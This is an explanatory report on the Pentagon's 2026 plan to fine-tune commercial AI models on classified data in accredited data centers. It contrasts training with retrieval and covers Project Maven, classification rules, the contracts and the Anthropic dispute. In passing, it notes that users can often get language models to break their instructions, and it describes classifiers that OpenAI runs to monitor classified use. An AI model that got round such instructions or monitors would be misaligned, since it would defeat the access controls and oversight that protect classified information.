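# The Pentagon's plan to train AI models on classified data in accredited data centers

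## Training, classified information and accredited computing

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A copy of a company's model would sit with the data in an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only if they held a security clearance.

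The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. In 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order rebranding it the Department of War, although officially changing the name takes an act of Congress, as Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Official papers therefore use both names.

Commercial AI models were already running on some of the Pentagon's classified networks when the article came out. The plan would add training, which, unlike ordinary use, changes a model's weights.

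### What training changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, describes the structure as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight is the strength of one connection. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The model makes a guess about an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

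For a model that writes text, the guess is usually about the next word or fragment of a word. If the model gave probability p to the word that in fact came next, the standard measure of error is −log p. That is zero when the model was certain and right, about 0.7 when it gave the word even odds, and about 4.6 when it gave the word one chance in a hundred. Each weight then moves by a simple rule:

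new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Training uses the model's error in predicting each passage to adjust its weights, making that passage more predictable. A model learns French grammar and the capital of Peru this way, and it could learn a secret the same way.

Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. A military version of a commercial model would presumably come from fine-tuning, since the costly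 pre-training is already done.

Inference is the use of a model after training. The model computes an answer from the user's input and its weights, without changing the weights. Developers can keep a model up to date by fine-tuning it from time to time, which changes the weights, or by connecting it to a database of recent facts, which changes only the input it receives during inference.

An invented two-page report, marked Secret, shows why the difference matters for secrets. According to the report, the radar at Cape Orlan shuts down for maintenance every Thursday between two and four in the morning, and the source is a technician at the station.

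Suppose an analyst pastes a report on the radar at Cape Orlan into a chat window and asks what it means for a planned flight. The model can answer because the report is part of its input. In many systems the software finds and inserts the report, a technique known as retrieval, but the effect on the model is the same. The report doesn't change the model's weights, so once the system clears the session, a colleague who asks about the radar gets an answer that doesn't draw on the report.

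This depends on the software around the model clearing the session. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026), a Fortune article on the companies that fit commercial models into secret networks, German explained that a document uploaded to an ordinary commercial service may be stored temporarily where the provider can see it, or be used in later training. For this reason, operators of secure government systems often set them to erase questions and answers at the end of a session.

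Now suppose that engineers fine-tune the model on ten thousand reports, including the Cape Orlan report. Each sentence in that report slightly changes the model's weights. Deleting all ten thousand files and clearing every user's sessions afterwards will not undo those changes. Someone who attaches no document and asks when the Cape Orlan radar is down might get the right hours, a garbled version, or nothing. The weights contain no index of the reports that shaped them, so the engineers cannot look up whether this one left a trace. They can only test the model by asking it questions. Discarding the trained copy and returning to the original is certain to remove any trace of the report, but it also removes everything useful that the model learned from the other 9,999.

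### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

Whether such a trace does any harm depends on who is asking, and US rules on this are stricter than the familiar stamps suggest. The basic text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It sets three levels of classification according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
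- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

An official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe the damage that its disclosure could cause. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans, weapons systems, or intelligence sources and methods. If there is significant doubt about the classification level, the official must choose the lower one.

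Classification applies to information more than to the document that contains it. People who summarise, paraphrase or restate classified material must therefore carry its markings over to the new document, a practice called derivative classification. A one-line summary that gives the maintenance hours at Cape Orlan is as secret as the report, and there is no obvious reason why that would change if a model wrote it. Agencies can also classify a compilation of unclassified items when the items together reveal a connection that none reveals alone. The order predates language models and does not mention them, but this provision could matter a good deal because finding connections across many files is one of the main attractions of training a model on them.

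Under the Obama administration's order, a person may see classified information only if they have been found eligible (commonly called having a security clearance), have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires access to *specific* classified information for a lawful and authorised government function.

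A clearance means the government has judged that someone can be trusted with material up to a certain level, but it does not entitle them to any particular secret. Need-to-know applies to a particular person and a particular piece of information, and the holder of a document must check it, along with identity and clearance, before handing the document over. A naval officer who buys fuel and holds a Top Secret clearance has no right to see the Cape Orlan report, even though the report is only Secret. Agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement alone for historians, former presidents and some former senior appointees, provided that they take steps to protect the information.

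The same holds for employees of private companies, who can obtain clearances through a government process for industry. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) contains the rules that the Defense Information Systems Agency, part of the Pentagon, sets for companies that host Pentagon data. It requires the staff who run a cloud for Secret information to be US citizens with at least a Secret clearance. Even with a clearance, they do not normally have approval to read the customer's data, because they have no need to know it, although according to the guide their duties may make them able to read it.

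Some classified information is kept in compartments, which are open only to people whom officials have specifically admitted. The Secretary of Defense and a few other senior officials can create a compartment, which the order calls a special access program, when the threat to certain information is exceptional and the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Intelligence agencies have a parallel category, sensitive compartmented information. In the invented case, the maintenance hours might be shared with all the planners who need them, while the technician's name is kept in a compartment open to only a dozen people.

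Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gave German a more realistic example. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. That analyst may well hold the same clearance as a colleague on the China desk, but neither can read the other's files. A document store can enforce these restrictions because every document in it has a marking and can have its own list of readers, but a model's weights have no separate parts that can be marked this way.

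### Accreditation and Impact Levels

Classified information must also be held in an approved place. Accreditation is an official's decision that a facility or computer system may hold information up to a given classification. The rule is clearest for compartmented intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires them to process, store, use and discuss such information only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. The head of the agency concerned, or an official the head appoints, grants the accreditation and can revoke it. The head can also waive the uniform security requirements for a documented mission need, but can delegate that power only to someone other than the accrediting official.

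Secret and Top Secret material outside those compartments does not necessarily need a SCIF. For Secret cloud services on the Pentagon's own premises, DISA requires a secure room approved for open storage at the classification level of the information inside.

Approval of the room does not cover the computers in it. Commercial cloud services need two further decisions. DISA decides whether a service is secure enough to host Pentagon information, and the Pentagon office that wants to use the service decides whether to accept the remaining risk to its own data. DISA grants its approval to a particular service, not to a building or to everything else the company sells. "Accredited data center" is therefore probably shorthand for several approvals, covering both the premises and the systems in them.

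The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level (IL), which combines how sensitive the information is with how much harm its loss, corruption or unavailability would cause. DISA's guide defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. IL7 is also in use, but the guide doesn't define it.

| Level | Information | Who may have access as provider staff |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some unclassified information of low sensitivity | No restriction by nationality |
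| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to safeguard | US citizens, US nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Same as IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens only |
| IL7 | Above Secret, to judge by current usage | No rule in the guide |

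IL5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, while IL6 allows a system to hold Secret information. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok had cleared IL5 when they joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, according to Vincent. Users reach an IL6 system through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret communications, or another approved circuit. The provider must run the system on entirely dedicated infrastructure, separate from the rest of its business, though DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial cloud. Need-to-know still applies inside an IL6 cloud, so users are not entitled to see all the Secret information it holds.

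IL7 is less clearly defined. The guide stops at Secret, refers anything higher to other Pentagon policies, and mentions that the intelligence agencies offer approved cloud services above that level. An early edition had a section headed "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy, according to its change log, the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The War Department has since used the term officially, in a May 2026 announcement of agreements to put commercial AI on its "IL6 and IL7" networks, but it did not explain either label. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a news report on the announcement, described IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Since IL6 ends at Secret, IL7 most likely means Top Secret, including at least some compartmented material.

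## What AI could do with classified data from 2017 to 2025

The Pentagon started training AI models on military footage in 2017, almost nine years before its plan to train commercial models on classified data became public. These were vision models, which find and label objects in images. Commercial language models reached classified systems only in 2024. As far as is publicly known, they could process secret documents, but nobody trained them on any. Whether training was acceptable seems to have depended mostly on the kind of model.

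### Training vision models under Project Maven

The Pentagon was recording far more drone video than its staff could watch. Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, a small team, to automate part of the job for the war against Islamic State. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), he told the team to organise the labelling of data, develop or buy algorithms, and identify the computing power required.

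A vision model of this kind learns from images that people have labelled. For example, someone draws a box around a truck in a video frame and labels it "truck". The model predicts what is in the frame and where, and training compares that prediction with the box and label. After enough frames, the model can find trucks in footage that nobody has labelled.

Even for the demonstration that won Work over, one of the project's founders paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The story comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, which Kraus (2026) reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

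The project began with 38 classes of object and video from ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The Pentagon's existing computers were of little use for training, so the team built its own clusters of graphics processors. Allen reported that the first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017.

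It is harder to establish how much of the training data was classified. The best evidence is a talk that Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, gave in the summer of 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he said that a data-labelling company would provide services on both the unclassified and classified networks so that the Pentagon's workforce could label its data and prepare it for machine learning. Cukor was describing a plan, and he did not say what footage was on which network. Still, there is little reason to prepare data for machine learning on a classified network unless someone intends to train a model on that data.

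In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, Conger and Cameron report that a spokesperson for Google, the best-known contractor, said its part was to provide software for recognising objects "on unclassified data". This is plausible because Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud service for secret information at the time.

The Intercept (2019) found from leaked emails that in October 2017 Google sent raw, unclassified images from an airborne surveillance system to CrowdFlower, a company that splits work into tiny tasks for people around the world. The people who labelled the images did not know they were working for Google or the military. CrowdFlower had many workers in countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, but The Intercept did not report where the people who labelled these images lived.

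Contractors' security was also uneven. Someone in Russia reportedly hacked Clarifai, another company on the project, and Clarifai did not immediately tell the Pentagon, according to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018). Two years later, the Pentagon's Inspector General audited how four parts of the Pentagon and two contractors protected AI data, and found that they did not consistently apply the necessary security controls.

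Google let its Project Maven contract run out in 2019 after employees protested. Another company maintained Google's algorithms, which stayed in use until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Other developers continued the work, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists five awards between September 2018 and February 2020. Three went to ECS Federal, the staffing company through which the Pentagon had also routed Google's work. One went to MORSE Corporation and one to Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners. The developers produced an improved algorithm about every six months. The public version of the evaluation omits most details of what each award covered.

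Early accounts disagree about how well the models worked. A week after the first deployment, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Manson's account, as Kraus relates it, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had started to help. The two figures may measure different things, and a model that does well on one set of footage often does badly when the terrain, altitude or camera changes.

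When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models had not adapted to snow or tanks, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American officers gathered more satellite images and pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and the team retrained the models overnight on the line of tanks heading for Kyiv. Later the Pentagon trained models on a large collection of data on Chinese vessels, and they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson did not say how much of this material was classified.

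The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. The project has since generated millions of labels, according to the agency's own *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2024 the NGA invited bids for another labelling contract, worth up to $708 million and lasting up to seven years, and posted the full request on a classified website. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup that specialises in labelling data for classified systems, won the contract, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*.

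Cukor's remarks and the choice of that company make it very likely that the government trained vision models on classified images well before 2026, although no official has publicly named a specific model and the classified dataset used to train it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (2024) also lists natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, among the work that the contract's labels will support. The agency did not specify which text or models.

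Vision models also pose a smaller secrecy problem than language models, which may be why training them on military data caused so little argument over secrecy. A model trained to recognise 38 classes of object can output only a label, a position in the image and perhaps a measure of confidence, so it can't reveal who took the picture or why. Someone who stole it could learn which objects the Pentagon can recognise, which could be valuable, but a language model can write any sentence, including one from a secret report.

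### Language models that read but did not learn

A Microsoft executive told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the company had built the first major language model to run entirely cut off from the internet. US intelligence agencies wanted it to analyse top-secret information. The CIA had launched a service like ChatGPT the year before, but only for unclassified work. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that Microsoft spent 18 months on the project and overhauled an existing supercomputer in Iowa. It then placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud that only the US government could reach. When the article came out, the model was live and answering questions, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

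Microsoft made this model static, so it could read files but not learn from them. William Chappell, the company's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said the government could keep its model "clean" this way. He told Manson that a model trained on its users' questions might later give them away.

Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so Microsoft could keep users' questions and files out of the weights by not training on them. That choice made sense because the roughly 10,000 people who could in theory use the service would not all have had the same need-to-know. A shared model trained on one user's files might have repeated their contents to any of the others.

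Six months later, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened a second route. Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, Palantir supplied the software in which officials would use them, and AWS supplied the underlying cloud. Anthropic and Palantir said in a joint press release in November 2024 that the models would run in Palantir's IL6 environment, which can hold information up to Secret. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described that environment as one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems.

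The companies expected officials to use Claude to sift large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. A model can do all of this by inference alone, and the press release does not mention training on the government's documents. Until early 2026, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, which German traces to the 2024 arrangement.

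In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for national security customers. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said it could work in top-secret settings. Anthropic said that, compared with its ordinary models, Claude Gov refused less often when given classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, was stronger in languages that matter for national security, and interpreted cybersecurity data better.

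Changes like these normally require further training, but Anthropic did not describe the training data, say whether any of it was classified, or say where the training took place. It said only that it had built the models based on direct feedback from government customers and had put them through the same safety tests as its other models. Anthropic again called the models custom-built when it announced its share of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype contracts.

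The four improvements do not establish whether Anthropic trained its models on classified data. A company could train a model to stop refusing documents marked "Secret" by having it summarise thousands of fictional reports with that marking. Foreign-language text and cybersecurity data are plentiful in unclassified form, and a model could learn the style of intelligence reports from declassified ones. The "feedback" might also have been unclassified, such as a remark that the model kept declining a certain type of request, but if it included transcripts of real sessions, some of it was probably classified. Anthropic most likely used unclassified or invented material, since that would have been far simpler, but it has not said so.

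### How retrieval works

A static model has no information about last week's intelligence reports unless they are in its input. Analysts can paste in documents by hand, though uploads are often limited in size. A retrieval system searches for relevant documents automatically.

A small industry now sells secure AI tools to government agencies. Ask Sage, one of the companies that German describes, sells software that lets officials use approved commercial models to ask questions about their own restricted data. In April 2026, it had subscriptions from 14,000 teams at 27 government agencies.

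German illustrates the method with an analyst who works on Iraq and asks her AI assistant how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The answer is in recent classified reports on naval deployments. The system would deal with her question roughly as follows, though the details differ from product to product:

1. Long before she logs in, software converts the reports into plain text and splits them into short passages. Unstructured, Brian Raymond's company, does this conversion for government files, including some in exotic classified formats.
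2. A small model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software stores the vectors in an index, along with the passages and a record of who may read them.
3. The analyst types her question. The system checks her identity and searches only the documents that she has permission to read.
4. The system turns her question into a vector as well, and looks for the passages whose vectors are most similar to it.
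5. It copies the best few passages into the model's input, next to her question.
6. The language model, perhaps a commercial one such as Gemini running on secure servers, reads the passages and writes an answer.
7. When she ends the session, the system erases the question, the passages and the answer.

The fourth step is what separates retrieval from an ordinary keyword search. A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

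similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

For vectors without negative numbers, the result runs from 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The first measures how much a text is about warships, and the second how much it is about the Gulf. The analyst's question has the vector (3, 4). A passage on ships arriving in the Gulf has the vector (4, 3), so it scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage on Gulf weather, at (0, 5), scores 0.8, and one on naval recruitment, at (5, 0), scores 0.6. The system would pick the passage on arriving ships first, even if that passage used the word "destroyers" instead of "warships".

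A secret report on submarine patrols in the Gulf might score a perfect 1.0. But if the analyst has no need to know about submarines, the system should never compare that report with her question, because the third step comes before the fourth. The order matters because a system that gave the model every relevant passage and told it to withhold some of them from her would depend on the model following that instruction, and users can often get a language model to break its instructions.

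In German's version, the analyst has access only to a library of documents on Iraq. If she asks about covert sources in China, the system finds nothing because the library has no documents about them, and the model cannot answer from memory because it was not trained on such documents.

Her question about warships also shows how retrieval can go wrong. Suppose Monday's report lists eleven ships and Wednesday's lists two departures. If the search finds only Monday's passage, the model will probably answer eleven, because it has no access to the later report. Counts are difficult in general, because the right number may depend on dozens of reports and the search gives the model only a few passages.

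### Read-only use compared with training

Training would have let the model learn what was in the reports instead of looking them up. The table compares training with lookup for a set of classified documents.

| | Read-only use with retrieval | Training on the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is held | In the document library, and in the model's input during a session | In the original documents and possibly in the weights |
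| How access is revoked | Remove the person from the document's list of readers | Take the whole model away from that person |
| How a fact is corrected or deleted | Replace or delete the document and update the index | Train again from an earlier copy of the model, without the document |
| How an answer is traced to its source | Look at the passages in the input | No reliable way |
| What skill the model gains | None that lasts beyond the session | It can get better at a whole kind of task |

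If maintenance of the radar in the invented Cape Orlan report moves from Thursday to Friday, a clerk running a retrieval system can replace the report, and the next answer will be right. Engineers could fine-tune a trained model again on the new report, but it might still output "Thursday" in response to an unusually worded question. If a flight planner moves to a job unrelated to the radar, the clerk can take the planner's name off the retrieval system's access list for that one report. Nobody can remove access to a single report inside a trained model, so the planner either keeps the model, along with whatever it absorbed, or loses it altogether.

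Intelligence analysts need to trace an answer to its source, such as a satellite or a single technician. Retrieval helps because the passages in the input show what the model was given when it answered. But the model may have misread them or added something from its earlier training, so a careful analyst still has to check the original report.

Retrieval can also leave classified information outside the library. An operator may forget to turn on session erasure, or may have good reasons to keep records. Arize AI, another company in German's article, tests and monitors retrieval systems to find errors and false answers. To work out why an answer was wrong, an engineer generally needs to see the question, the passages and the answer together. A log of such sessions contains classified information, and because it collects many analysts' questions, it may reveal more about an agency's interests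 than any single report. Temporary copies in a cache carry the same risk while they last. Logs and cached copies need the same protection as the library, and so does the index, since its vectors come from classified text.

The last row of the table is the main argument for training. Retrieval supplies facts, but it does not teach the model how an analyst reads an image. An experienced analyst may see a tarpaulin, tyre tracks and a shadow and conclude that the tarpaulin covers a missile launcher. Some of that knowledge is in manuals, which a retrieval system could add to the model's input. Language models can also pick up a pattern from a few worked examples in their input. But the input holds a limited number of examples, the model does not retain the pattern after the session, and much of what the analyst knows has never been written down.

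Maven's models learned this kind of skill from labels. In Ukraine in 2022, they got better at spotting tanks in the snow because the team retrained them. Using a retrieval system to give officers every report on Russian armour would not have improved the models. NGA is now working on better ways to turn the observations its analysts record in their daily work into labels for its vision models.

A language model trained on thousands of analysts' reports might gain something similar, such as a sense of which sources tend to exaggerate. But it would also have learned the reports' contents. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who now studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German this was "kind of a Catch-22". A model that has been fed enough "knows too much", she said, and one that hasn't can't do its job.

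## The contracts and strategy that preceded the plan

From June 2025 to early March 2026, the Pentagon hired four AI companies to build prototypes, ordered its own offices to open their data to AI, and began moving more commercial models onto its classified networks. Training on classified data would require company staff with security clearances, models on secure systems, and a way to find the data, and the Pentagon was putting all three in place. No known public document from these months mentions such training, though the government has blacked out large parts of the contracts.

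### Four prototype agreements

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, made the first award to OpenAI in June 2025. The contract was an "other transaction agreement", which avoids most of the usual procurement rules. The Pentagon's notice, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, covers prototypes for both "warfighting" and enterprise work, meaning the running of the organisation. OpenAI emphasised administration, giving as examples better health care for service members and their families, simpler ways to look at data on programs and purchases, and cyber defence. OpenAI said that every use had to comply with its usage policies.

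A month later, CDAO (2025) announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of answering a single question. A Pentagon official had already told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI's agents would take over mundane tasks from people.

Each of the four agreements allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million. The HigherGov database lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as $1,999,999, about 1% of that limit, probably because it counts only money the Pentagon has committed. The Pentagon has since extended the OpenAI agreement by a year, to June 2027.

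The announcements gave few details of the terms. More came out in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The news site had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies agreed to tell the Pentagon how well their best models perform, what they expect AI to do next, and what they think of the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. Google was also to brief officials, sometimes in classified settings, on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases".

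A benchmark dataset is a test with an answer key. For example, the Pentagon might collect 200 intelligence reports, write three questions about each, and have experienced analysts supply the answers. A company's engineers would run the model on the 600 questions, which is inference rather than training, and count how many it got right.

Suppose the model scores 90 percent on most questions, but only 40 percent on those where two reports conflict. The engineers could fine-tune it on thousands of fictional pairs of conflicting reports, which would keep the real reports out of the weights. Fine-tuning it on the 200 real reports would be quicker, but would make the test unreliable, because the model might have memorised the answers. A company therefore has a good reason, apart from secrecy, not to train on a benchmark. The Intercept did not report whether any of the datasets were classified,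 or whether the Pentagon ever handed one over.

The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The quoted phrase appears in all four contracts and could well mean fine-tuning. It could also mean better prompts, better software around the model, or feedback that a company considers when it trains its next general model. The Intercept quoted no clause that mentions training data or a training location.

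Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told the news site that the papers appeared to be the first to spell out how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called such self-reporting a conflict of interest. Her objection would also apply to leaks of secrets, since the companies that know most about what a trained model might reveal also sell it.

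### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. His six-page memo, which the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, is meant to give three million staff access to leading models at all classification levels. These are the orders that bear most on the later plan:

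| Subject | What Hegseth ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Data catalogues | Every part of the Pentagon must list its data and how to get access to it, at all classification levels | 30 days |
| Refusals to share data | An office that denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering | 7 days |
| New models | CDAO must arrange with companies to deploy their latest models quickly | 30 days after each public release |
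| Contract terms | Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| Obstacles | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute | None |
| Computing | The Pentagon will pay for much more computing and work with other agencies on technical standards for new secure data centers | None |

The orders on data come closest to what training would require. Hegseth authorised CDAO to direct the release of any Pentagon data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines, and told the under secretary for intelligence and security to treat intelligence data the same way. Three days later, according to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he complained that too much data was "invisible to operators, engineers and industry" who could help to exploit it. He said the deputy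 secretary could reassign or dismiss people over persistent barriers to access.

Although a "valid purpose" sounds easier to show than a need to know particular information, the need-to-know rule comes from an executive order, and Hegseth's wording keeps the security guidelines in force.

His Barrier Removal Board raises a similar question, since an executive order isn't a statute either. A Pentagon board presumably cannot waive a president's order unless the order allows it. It could more easily waive the Pentagon's own rules, such as parts of DISA's requirements for cloud providers. Hegseth also wanted faster "authorizations to operate", the approvals a computer system needs before anyone may use it, and wanted offices to accept each other's approvals. Both changes would shorten the wait for a secure training system as much as for any other.

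The order on secure data centers comes closest to the plan that MIT Technology Review reported two months later. In his speech, Hegseth said the president had directed the government to build data centers on military land, and he named Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, SpaceX and Microsoft as partners. The Pentagon could train models in such centers, but it would also need them for inference if three million people were to use the latest models.

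The 30-day rule for new models would make training on classified data harder to keep up. Engineers can't normally transfer the effects of fine-tuning from one model to its successor. If a company released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing four times a year or keep using an older model, which Hegseth had just told it not to do. A retrieval system avoids this problem because the new model can use the same document library as the old one. A permanent training facility, with the data already in place, would make repeated training easier, though no official has given this as a reason for building one.

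The public text of the memo does not mention training models on classified or other military data. The closest it comes is a rule against models with ideological "tuning", which is about how companies shape their products. Hegseth wrote of "AI exploitation" of data, which could cover search, retrieval and training.

A companion memo of the same date concerns Advana, the Pentagon's main platform for data analysis. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Pentagon would expand the core of Advana into a "War Data Platform" that gives AI agents standardised and secure access to data. This points towards agents retrieving data, such as figures on fuel stocks, rather than training on it.

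Some news coverage made the policy sound more like training. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) described a push to "feed as much of the military's data as possible" into AI. "Feed" can mean either placing documents in a model's input or training on them, and Hegseth's speech doesn't make clear which he meant. The strategy also has a classified annex on special initiatives. The Pentagon may therefore have been planning in January to train on classified data without saying so publicly, but the published memo is not evidence that it was.

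### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" predated the memo. In the autumn of 2025, while Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked it to drop its usage policy and allow all lawful uses. According to the lawsuit Anthropic filed in March, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company agreed, except that it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then extended its demand from GenAI.mil to every use of Claude.

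Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company four days to accept. If it didn't, the Pentagon would either force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act or declare it a "supply-chain risk". Congress created the supply-chain label to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers, and Anthropic knew of no earlier case of the government applying it to an American company. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but Hegseth said the Pentagon could keep using it for up to six months.

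Accounts of the designation give different dates because Hegseth made it in two steps. He announced it on X on 27 February, then sent a formal letter, dated 3 March, on the evening of 4 March. The Intercept therefore dates it to March. A federal judge later overturned the designation.

In the complaint, Anthropic also lists work on "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" among Claude's uses in defence. The company had therefore changed a model's weights for classified work, which it had not said outright when it announced Claude Gov. It again did not describe the training data.

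The company had at least some of the arrangements that classified training would need. The Pentagon had given it a facility clearance, and many of its staff had personal security clearances. In 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. This showed that an AI company could bring a model into a highly classified setting, but evaluation uses only inference, so it does not show that anyone trained the model there.

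### xAI and OpenAI agree to classified use

Claude was the only leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so breaking with Anthropic meant finding a replacement. xAI, Musk's AI company, had already signed an agreement to let the military use its Grok model on those systems, a defence official told Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 23 February 2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. The company did not respond to questions, and neither side published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers anything beyond inference. Google and OpenAI were still negotiating, and defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

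OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the next day, is more informative than anything xAI or the Pentagon has released about such a deal. It sets out three practical safeguards:

- **Cloud only.** The models run in data centers and not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.
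- **A safety system run by OpenAI.** The company keeps control of the safeguards around the model and can update them. It said it would not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off".
- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers stay involved.

The safety system includes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. For instance, if a user asked for a list of Americans to track, a classifier might mark the request as domestic surveillance, and the system could block it. OpenAI said the classifiers would let it independently check that the Pentagon was respecting the company's three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. A classifier has to process the secret questions it checks, so OpenAI's software,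 and possibly some of its cleared staff, would handle classified text even if nobody trained a model on it.

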